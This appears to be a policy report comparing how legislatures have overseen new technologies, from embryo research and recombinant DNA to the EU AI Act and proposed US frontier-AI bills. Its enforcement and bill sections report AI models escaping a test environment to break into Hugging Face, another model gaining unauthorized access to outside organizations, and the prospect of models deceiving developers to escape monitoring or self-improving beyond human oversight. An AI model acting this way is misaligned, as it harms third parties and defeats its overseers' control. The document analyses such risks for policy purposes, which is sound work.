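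The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 made it a crime to create or keep an embryo outside the body without a license. It also created an authority whose chair could not be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and people from those professions had to make up fewer than half of the other members. Cave (2023), in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*, notes that the authority has survived several proposals to abolish or merge it.

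The committee was only partly responsible for this acceptance. Parliament's first vote after the report went heavily the other way, and opinion shifted while researchers made their case and the voluntary scheme ran. When opponents lost, it was in an open vote on the exact question they cared about. The Warnock Committee and the Belgian citizens' panel on AI both gave their governments non-binding advice, but the Warnock Committee's government turned its main recommendations into a bill and put the hardest one to a free vote.

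The act defined an embryo partly by reference to fertilization, but scientists later learned to clone animals without fertilizing an egg. In 2001 a British court held that the act did not cover cloned human embryos, and Parliament rushed through a ban on placing one in a woman's womb. Higher courts reversed the ruling, but for a few months a well-drafted law seemed not to cover one of the most controversial techniques in its field. An AI law that defines its scope by training computation could fail in the same way.

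The 14-day limit had the opposite problem. It barely restricted researchers for 25 years because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab that long. In 2016 two teams came close, and in 2024 the authority recommended extending the limit to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). Parliament will have to decide whether 14 days was a moral boundary or a compromise suited to the science of 1984.

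### Genetic engineering without a new law

In 1973 American scientists put foreign DNA into bacteria that could copy it, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that an engineered microbe might escape and spread disease. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to pause the riskiest experiments, and they largely did.

In February 1975, about 140 scientists met with some lawyers, officials and journalists at Asilomar, California, to agree on safety rules. *Germ Line Gene Editing* recounts that Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts complained that the participants "were making public policy" and "making it in private". Time's *Doomsday* describes scare headlines after the meeting and growing doubts about letting biologists police themselves.

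The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned the others to one of four levels of laboratory containment. For riskier work, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that would probably die outside the laboratory. A university that broke the rules could lose its federal grants. Private companies faced no such penalty, but most chose to comply, according to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982).

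Cambridge, Massachusetts, also adopted a small public framework of its own. In 1976 its mayor tried to stop the research at Harvard, warning that something "could crawl out of the laboratory". The universities agreed to pause some of the work while a board of eight citizens heard the evidence. In February 1977 the elected city council allowed the work to resume under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

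Congress seemed likely to follow with a national law. The 1977 bills would mostly have applied the NIH guidelines to everyone, including industry. Few members objected to those standards, but they disagreed about who should enforce them. A House bill would have overridden stricter local rules, while Kennedy's Senate bill let places like Cambridge keep them. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* also reports that a senior House member asked a Harvard lobbyist to write a replacement bill, in which congressional staff then found errors.

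Meanwhile, scientists were becoming less worried, as new experiments suggested that the usual lab bacteria were very unlikely to survive or cause disease outside the lab. At a conference in June 1977, 137 scientists signed a letter opposing Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, which is firmly on their side. The scientists had an interest in avoiding regulation, but later experience supported their view of the risk. No bill passed, and the NIH began loosening its guidelines in 1978.

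The guidelines were poorly suited to commercial products. In 1983 the NIH approved the first outdoor test of bacteria engineered to protect crops from frost. A federal judge blocked the test the next year because the agency had not properly studied the environmental effects. The White House then worked out which agencies should regulate what, and published the result in June 1986 as the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology.

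The framework was based on the idea that officials should judge a product by its risks, not by whether it was genetically engineered. The FDA would regulate drugs and food, the Agriculture Department would regulate plants that might be pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency would regulate pesticides and certain microbes. All three would use statutes Congress had written for other purposes.

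This worked smoothly for medicines. The FDA had already approved insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982, using the same process as for any other drug. Other products did not fit the existing categories well. The FDA treated the added DNA in a fast-growing salmon as a new "animal drug" because it changed how the fish's body worked, and took about 20 years to approve the salmon. In 2011 the Agriculture Department decided it could not review a weedkiller-resistant grass as a plant pest because the maker had used no plant-pest DNA.

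### Does this show that a new statute is unnecessary?

Genetic engineering is the best example of legitimate oversight that began without a new statute. Laboratories followed public rules within three years and caused no known epidemic. The rules were also easy to correct. If Congress had written the 1976 guidelines into law, it might have taken years to remove restrictions that scientists soon knew were excessive.

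But public authorities already had strong powers over the technology when it was invented. The NIH could enforce its guidelines because universities needed its money, and a company could not sell an engineered drug without the FDA's permission. The leading frontier AI developers, by contrast, do not depend on federal research grants, and no existing law requires them to get approval for a general-purpose model. When officials looked for an older statute to use on Fable in June 2026, they found export controls, which suited it much less well than drug law suited insulin.

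The outcome was also partly luck. Congress failed to act in 1977 mainly because its members could not agree, and the microbes turned out to be less dangerous than people had feared. If one company had ignored the guidelines and released something harmful, the lack of a statute would have looked like negligence. Most companies were willing to comply, but that is weak evidence of what they would have done if the rules had been very expensive to follow.

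Public acceptance was uneven too. People welcomed engineered insulin, but in 2018 the Pew Research Center found that 49 percent of Americans thought genetically modified food was worse for their health than other food. Most scientific reviews disagree, so the public's view may reflect distrust more than actual danger from the food. Congress eventually legislated on particular disputes. It required labels on bioengineered food in 2016, and a rider to a December 2015 spending law blocked the clinical use of heritable changes to human embryos. *Germ-Line Editing and Congressional Reaction* (2017) criticizes the rider for cutting short a national discussion.

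The Coordinated Framework is a reasonable template for overseeing AI products that an agency already reviews, such as software that helps doctors read scans. It is a weak template for overseeing the release of frontier models, because they have no existing approval process like the FDA's for drugs to build on.

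## What AI laws have other legislatures passed?

The European Union and South Korea passed general AI laws in 2024, and Japan passed one in 2025. In 2024, the British government promised a law for frontier developers but has not delivered it. China regulates AI mainly through rules written by its internet regulator.

| | Who drafted it | Time to pass | What binds frontier developers | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
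|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | European Commission | 37 months from proposal to final vote | Duties to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | Requests for information; no formal investigation yet |
| South Korea | Members of the National Assembly | About four and a half years from the first bill | Risk management for the largest models; labels on AI output | Fines suspended until at least January 2027 |
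| Japan | Cabinet Office | 3 months from bill to law | A duty to try to cooperate with government policy | The law has no penalties |
| Britain | No law yet | – | Nothing specific to frontier models | Voluntary testing only |
| China | Cyberspace Administration, with other agencies | About 3 months from draft to final rules | Security assessment and registration before public release | Regulators decide which services may register |

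### How general-purpose models got into the EU's AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU laws, and the elected Parliament and the Council of national ministers amend and pass them. The Commission consulted the public on AI in 2020 and published its proposal in April 2021. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2024) describes the lobbying that followed. The American Chamber of Commerce in the EU wanted a narrower definition of AI, while the European Consumer Organisation wanted basic duties for every AI system. A think tank representing large online platforms predicted that the act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years, a figure that other economists disputed.

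The proposal regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as policing and medical devices. A model that could do thousands of things had no obvious place in this scheme.

The Council added general-purpose AI to its version in December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But it left the Commission to impose some requirements later through implementing acts, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (2023). Parliament wrote a layered set of duties into its own version in June 2023. That November, with a deal close, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for the developers of these models instead of binding rules. France and Germany each had a start-up that they hoped would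 compete with the American companies. Negotiators kept the binding rules and agreed on a text on December 9. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* records Parliament's final vote as 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the act entered into force on August 1, 2024.

Every developer of a general-purpose model now has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, must also test them, reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. These risks include manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as catastrophes, so the act covers more than the American bills do.

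Developers do not need permission before releasing a model, unlike the makers of drugs or aircraft. The EU's slow process also helped in one respect, because the act would have contained almost nothing on frontier models if the EU had passed the 2021 proposal in three months, as Japan did with its bill.

### A code written outside Parliament

The act leaves it to a voluntary code of practice to specify which tests a developer should run and how to secure a model. The Commission's AI Office organized the code, and thirteen independent experts led the drafting. Nearly 1,000 people took part, including developers, academics and members of civil society groups. Developers also had separate workshops with the experts, which campaigners criticized as privileged access.

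In March 2025 several members of Parliament who had negotiated the act complained that a draft of the code made some risk assessments optional that they had meant to be compulsory. They had no vote on the code, because the Commission and representatives of national governments decided whether it was adequate. The final version appeared in July 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

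The code is much more specific than the act. A developer that signs the safety chapter must give the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each new model with systemic risk. It has five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, and two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed none of it. Both companies must still obey the act and must find another way to show that they do. The Commission has said that companies that have not signed the code can expect more requests for information.

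### The AI Office's first cases

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model directly, require a developer to fix a problem and, in the worst cases, have a model withdrawn from the European market. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that the Commission can also make a developer's safety promises legally binding, which no American official can do with the White House Accord. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

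On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their heavier duties.

Its first difficult case concerns two incidents from the summer. OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. By November the Commission was asking for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies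 had changed since.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The Commission may have no case. The act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think the exemption covers both incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument would be stronger if the models involved, or close versions of them, were already on sale in Europe.

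*Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, insists the existing rules are adequate for rogue AI agents. But the EU based its AI act on product law, which mostly applies once something is for sale, and a capable model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. If a court agrees with lawyers who say the act doesn't cover such models, the rules will not cover an important part of the problem. American drafters could avoid this gap by covering models that a company uses or tests internally.

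### Rules postponed before they applied

Most of the EU's original 2021 proposal has yet to take effect. The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but technical standards were late and many national governments had not prepared. By March, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point.

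In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), less than a week before the high-risk rules would have applied. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. The package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from December 2, 2026.

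The omnibus did not delay the duties on frontier developers. Those duties depended on one office in Brussels and an existing code of practice, while the high-risk rules needed regulators in every member state and dozens of technical standards. A narrow American law with a single regulator would be more like the part of the AI Act that started on time.

### South Korea's grace period

Members of South Korea's National Assembly introduced the first AI bill in 2020, but it lapsed when that assembly's term ended in 2024. The next assembly's science committee merged 19 bills into one, held a public hearing and sent it to the full chamber, which passed the AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024. The science ministry then wrote a decree with the details and opened it to public comment before the act took effect on January 22, 2026.

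Most of the act is about promoting the industry, but it also requires companies to tell users when a product relies on generative AI, label realistic fake images and video, and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care, hiring and lending. Developers of the largest models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the ministry.

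The decree applies those last duties, the strictest on safety, only to models that used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training (ten times the EU's threshold) and meet other tests of capability and impact. When the act took effect, officials said that no model anywhere yet qualified.

The penalties are also light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. It wanted to give companies time to adjust, since many start-ups had said they did not understand what the law required. Civil society groups complained that the act did little for people harmed by AI systems, such as job applicants rejected by an automated system.

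### Japan, Britain and China

Japan's government designed its law to encourage AI. An expert panel advised the Cabinet Office, which took public comments on the panel's interim report. The cabinet sent a bill to parliament in February 2025, and parliament passed it on May 28. The law created an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and lets officials investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies. Developers have to "endeavor" to cooperate, but they face no fine if they don't. When users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, made sexualized images of real people in January 2026, Japanese officials asked X, xAI's sister company, to improve its safeguards. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X over the same problem under an older EU law on online platforms.

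In Britain, the Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the "handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. The king's speech that July, which set out the government's plans, mentioned suitable legislation but no particular bill. Ministers expected to publish a short bill within months. They put it off in early 2025, partly to avoid diverging from the new Trump administration, and then decided to prepare a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Britain's main substitute for a law on frontier AI has been the government's testing institute.

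China issued binding rules quickly because they did not need a legislative vote. The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, took public comments and issued the final version with six other agencies in July. In response to the comments, the final rules exempted companies that do not offer their models to the public. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. This requirement is closer to licensing than anything in the EU's act, though much of the assessment concerns whether the chatbot produces politically forbidden content.

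The Chinese government put a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. The legislature instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 1, 2026. The article supports AI research and calls for stronger risk monitoring, but gives developers few specific duties. In November 2026 the country's economic planning agency announced that China would speed up AI legislation.

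### Can these laws reach American companies?

On paper, several of these legislatures can regulate foreign developers. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that puts a model on the European market, and foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU. South Korea also requires foreign companies above a certain size to appoint a local representative. China can tell its internet providers to block foreign services that break its rules, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there.

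Enforcement depends mainly on how much a company wants to sell in the country. The EU can threaten a fine based on worldwide revenue and exclusion from a market of about 450 million people. A $20,000 fine in South Korea might not make a company give up many customers there, but the company could also treat it as a routine expense. Developers can also keep products out of a market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some new models from Europe because of uncertainty about EU rules.

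The American government can also retaliate. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law in July 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Nobody has shown that this threat has slowed the AI cases, but it gives the Commission a reason to be cautious.

The EU's power is also limited to its own market. It can keep a model from European customers, but it cannot stop the developer from training the model in California or selling it to Americans. It could not keep Fable and Mythos available to Europeans in June, after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic.

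### Did legislators gain knowledge or control?

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post. Euractiv, a Brussels news site, reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the act. Both accounts could be true if the notice came after the post, or if it reached the Commission and nobody told Parliament.

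One limit of the act is that it entitles the Commission, but not members of Parliament, to developers' documents. The Commission must report to Parliament on how the law is working, but Parliament has no right to information comparable to the one the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had.

The Commission has gained power over the companies. When their voluntary answers were inadequate, it could demand better ones and threaten a fine, while Senator Budd could only ask for CAISI's research. It also has more people for the work than when it wrote the act. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, and the Commission has asked for 38 more. But the office still depends heavily on what developers choose to tell it. According to an open letter to EU leaders, summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the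 most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations.

Britain's example complicates the case for legislation because its AI institute works without an AI statute, yet British officials may in some respects know more about frontier models than Korean officials do. But that knowledge depends on the companies' continued cooperation, which Britain, unlike the EU, cannot compel.

There is less evidence that the AI Act has increased control over developers. By early December 2026 the Commission had not fined a frontier developer or ordered a model off the market under the Act. Its code may have made some companies more careful, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety policies before it existed, so it is hard to tell how much the law changed them. Four months is also a short time in which to judge an enforcement agency. Its decision on whether to open formal investigations will be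 the first real test of its powers.

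## What would the frameworks now proposed in the United States require?

The main federal bills would all make the largest AI developers prepare for catastrophic risks and let outsiders check their work. They differ most on the conditions for releasing a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model unless the Commerce Secretary found an imminent danger. Under the SAFE AI Act, the model would first have to meet government safety standards, and under the MONITOR Act, the developer would need the government's approval.

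| Proposal | Does a release need permission? | Who tests or assesses? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | No, but the developer must publish a report on the model | The developer; licensed private verifiers assess the largest companies | The Commerce Secretary, temporarily, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The model must meet government standards | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
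| MONITOR Act | Yes | Private verifiers | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| Senate talks (September) | Under discussion | In dispute | The government, subject to a court challenge |
| OpenAI's blueprint | No, but CAISI must evaluate the model | CAISI and private assessors | CAISI's evaluation cannot block it |
| Anthropic's leaked draft (October) | No | Evaluators who need no license | The government, if it proves an imminent catastrophic risk in court |

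### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 269-page draft covered much more than frontier models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists the bipartisan bills the draft absorbed, on subjects from fraud to the energy efficiency of data centers. One would write CAISI into law, as Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and colleagues from both parties had proposed in 2024. Roll Call reported that the draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI but end its authority after three years.

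The draft combined public disclosure by frontier developers with audits by licensed private verifiers, and set a penalty of $1 million per violation. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its effect on state laws made it harmful overall.

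Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced the frontier-model part as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this fast for Congress on any subject. The sponsors had changed some important definitions since the June draft. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had pointed out that the draft did not count a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring as a critical safety incident. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts it if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

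The July text also narrowed the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, whereas the June draft did not require the deaths or damage to come from one event. If a model helped criminals carry out 30 separate cyberattacks that each caused $50 million in damage, the total would be $1.5 billion, but no single attack would be large enough to count.

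Trahan released a revised version in November. It keeps the private verifiers and the power to block dangerous models, but unlike the July text it would not override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte has not joined the new bill, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

### Who would have to comply?

The July text sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier has its own duties as well as those of the tiers below it.

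| Tier | Threshold | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the government |
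| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

Any substantial training after the original run counts toward the computation threshold. Otherwise, a developer could keep the first run just under the threshold and do the rest of the training later. South Korea's law uses the same numerical threshold.

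The government could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This protects smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. But if developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could extend the law to cover those models. For a bill about catastrophes, missing a dangerous model is a more serious mistake than regulating a smaller firm unnecessarily.

The spending test reflects an argument by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) for regulating companies rather than individual models, based on something like their annual spending on AI research. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, said in a release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that this approach would spare start-ups. It might also spare some that should be covered, because a developer leaves the lowest tier only if it meets both the revenue and the spending test.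 A start-up that spent $12 billion on training and sold nothing would not need a safety framework, an auditor or a verifier. Congress could fix this by adding a higher spending threshold that applies regardless of revenue.

The Senate negotiators instead want to cover models with the most advanced capabilities. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

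### Should companies write their own standards?

The July FRONTIER text would require a large developer to write and follow its own safety framework. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for these frameworks and review them every year. The requirements would have to cover subjects such as cybersecurity, incident response and how the company decides whether to release a model. The developer would still choose the risk thresholds it uses to judge a model's abilities. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the power to make rules as "narrow", though an ambitious Under Secretary might demand more.

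The verifiers would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards were adequate. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model with safeguards in place is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits but has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is 1 percent of $5 trillion, or $50 billion, so the safeguards are adequate. If that chance were 5 percent, the expected damage would be $250 billion and the safeguards would be inadequate.

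No one can reliably tell a 1 percent chance of an unprecedented disaster from a 5 percent chance, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The test also lets benefits to customers and shareholders offset dangers to people who never use the model. Aircraft and reactor regulators consider costs and benefits too, but they turn those judgments into specific requirements that a manufacturer can check before applying.

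In September, a coalition demanded in a letter that the government set the safety standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, had published a similar proposal in August. ARI (2026) argues that without government assurance, frontier safety would depend on "developer-made promises". The SAFE AI Act also requires models to meet standards the government has written.

Supporters of flexible standards worry that government rules would soon go out of date. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". He wants verifiers to compete and to answer for real-world results. Companies also know their own models best, and several have written safety frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for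 Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus around publishing such frameworks.

Freedman's objection is strongest against rules that specify detailed testing methods, which could change before a rule took effect, and weaker against rules that set the level of risk the public should have to accept. A company has an interest in choosing a level its next model can meet. The government could set that level and let companies and verifiers work out how to measure it, much as Hadfield and Clark proposed for regulatory markets. The July bill sets a goal of this kind, but the goal is so broad that the verifiers would decide what it means.

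### Who would check the models?

Under the July text, a verifier would report on a very large developer at least every six months, and sooner if new information undermined its last report. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether that response was adequate. The Under Secretary would receive both the developer's explanation and the verifier's opinion.

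The developer could be fined for withholding records, missing a deadline or misrepresenting the results. The Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but the bill's list of punishable violations does not include rejecting a verifier's advice. The June draft similarly did not make an auditor's recommendations binding.

A verifier would lose its license if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored it. But the bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A plaintiff could sue only over death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. This protection would make it easier to recruit verifiers, but it would leave loss of a license as the main penalty for careless work.

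The MONITOR Act would also use private verifiers. Senator Schiff had written in September that one of the most promising suggestions was to put "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

The SAFE AI Act would put the government's own evaluators there instead. ARI also wants the government to do the assessments itself at first, because no private market for them exists yet, and would let approved private firms take over gradually if one developed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a California think tank, adds that with only about five frontier companies to assess, government testers might be faster and more independent. That depends on whether the government can hire them.

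Both FRONTIER and SAFE would cover models that a company uses internally. This would avoid the gap that might keep the EU from acting on the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents last summer. Under the July FRONTIER text, a large developer would normally send the Under Secretary a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. A very large developer's verifier would examine those risks too. SAFE would go further by having a model tested before the company's own staff began using it.

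Early testing reduces the danger from internal use, but testing can also be dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in began with a test, so government evaluators would need secure facilities as well as good tests.

### What would it take to block a model?

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too urgent.

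A developer that objected would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government would have to show that the evidence supported its order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts.

Anthropic had none of these protections when it received the Commerce Department's letter in June. An order under the bill would have to describe the danger and state what would end the restriction. The Secretary would send each order to four congressional committees within three days, and publish final orders with any necessary redactions.

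The July text also addresses the export-control loophole that worried Beier and MacCarthy. It would forbid any federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure, and any order issued another way would be unenforceable. But the ban depends on the government's reason for acting. The June letter cited military-intelligence uses, and a future administration could do the same and argue that the ban did not apply. A court would then have to determine the government's real reason.

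The SAFE draft seems to set a lower bar for blocking a new model. Hashim and colleagues describe a power to stop any release that looks unacceptably dangerous, which would not require an immediate threat. The bill would also give the government an emergency power. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said the power was meant for "serious and immediate danger". Her cosponsors are Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican.

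The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, would require a developer to win approval before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues say this would effectively formalize the Trump administration's current practice. The comparison fits what happened to GPT-5.6, but MONITOR would give the practice a legal basis it lacked in June. It would also bring back the problem of a slow regulator. If there were no deadline for a decision, a developer could wait indefinitely and never receive a refusal it could challenge.

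The idea of testing before release predates these bills. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have created a federal testing program to give Congress evidence for later regulation. The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to slow them or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*). That duty would help with any of the larger bills, because an order to suspend a model is useless if the developer cannot carry it out. A more drastic bill from Senator Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to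 ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

The Senate talks led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had produced no public text by mid-September. Stan, drawing on Reuters, reported that negotiators wanted to let the government block certain unsafe models but had not settled how much power to give it. They also disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said developers must work with government experts to test their models.

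### Limits on automated AI research

SAFE is the only one of the three main bills that would directly limit the pace of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design still better ones. The worry is that a company could let this process continue until people could no longer follow or correct the work. Testing each finished model would be a weak safeguard if several generations could appear between tests.

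The draft bill would let CAISI make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a specified level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The bill itself would not impose such a ban, so whether there was one would depend largely on who ran CAISI.

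A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce. CAISI might cap the computing power that a company's AI agents use for research, and inspectors could check the company's data center records. But the same computing power might produce more progress the next year if the agents found better methods. A limit on capabilities would address the danger more directly, but the government would need a measure of capability that companies could not easily manipulate. It would also have to decide what a developer should do with a model that turned out more capable than expected. Either kind of limit could put American companies behind foreign rivals without one.

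Other proposals would begin by collecting information. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop later models without human help. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the bill as a response to "Pacing the Frontier", a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

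ARI wants companies to file confidential quarterly reports on automated research, with figures an auditor could check, and to report major changes within four business days. Public companies have the same deadline for telling investors about many important events.

Monitoring is easier to defend than a limit on the pace of research, because officials need to know the current pace before they can set a sensible limit. But if research accelerated sharply, Congress might need months to pass a limit after it saw the reports. Giving CAISI a reserve power to impose one, as SAFE would, avoids that delay. The bill would be stronger if it also stated what evidence would justify using the power.

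### Fines and lawsuits

The July FRONTIER text allows civil penalties of up to $1 million for most violations, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent would be $600 million. A single violation would have to continue for 600 days to cost as much under FRONTIER. Violating an emergency order carries penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

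The U.S. attorney general would enforce these rules. State attorneys general could also sue if they had signed up to receive the federal reports, but a federal case over the same violation would pause the state's case.

SAFE would add civil penalties and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. If a model broke into another company's systems during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, this rule could give the victim a claim against the developer. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim would usually have to prove carelessness, which is hard when the developer holds most of the evidence.

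The duty of care in the Senate talks would instead require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A duty this broad can cover dangers that legislators did not foresee, and it goes out of date more slowly than a list of tests. But developers would find it hard to know in advance whether they had done enough. The duty would also have little effect unless the final text stated who could sue over a breach and whether they could do so before anyone was hurt.

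### What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for

OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models by a set deadline but would not let the evaluation block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology found that this requirement's strength would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to keep up with every new model. OpenAI also supports liability for severe harms, with no blanket protection for developers. The institute considers this the most important part of the plan because it would give companies a reason to act on the evaluation results. However, OpenAI stated it only as a principle.

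A company that released a model after a bad evaluation would at least create strong evidence against itself in a later lawsuit. That evidence would not help much if the damage exceeded what the company could pay.

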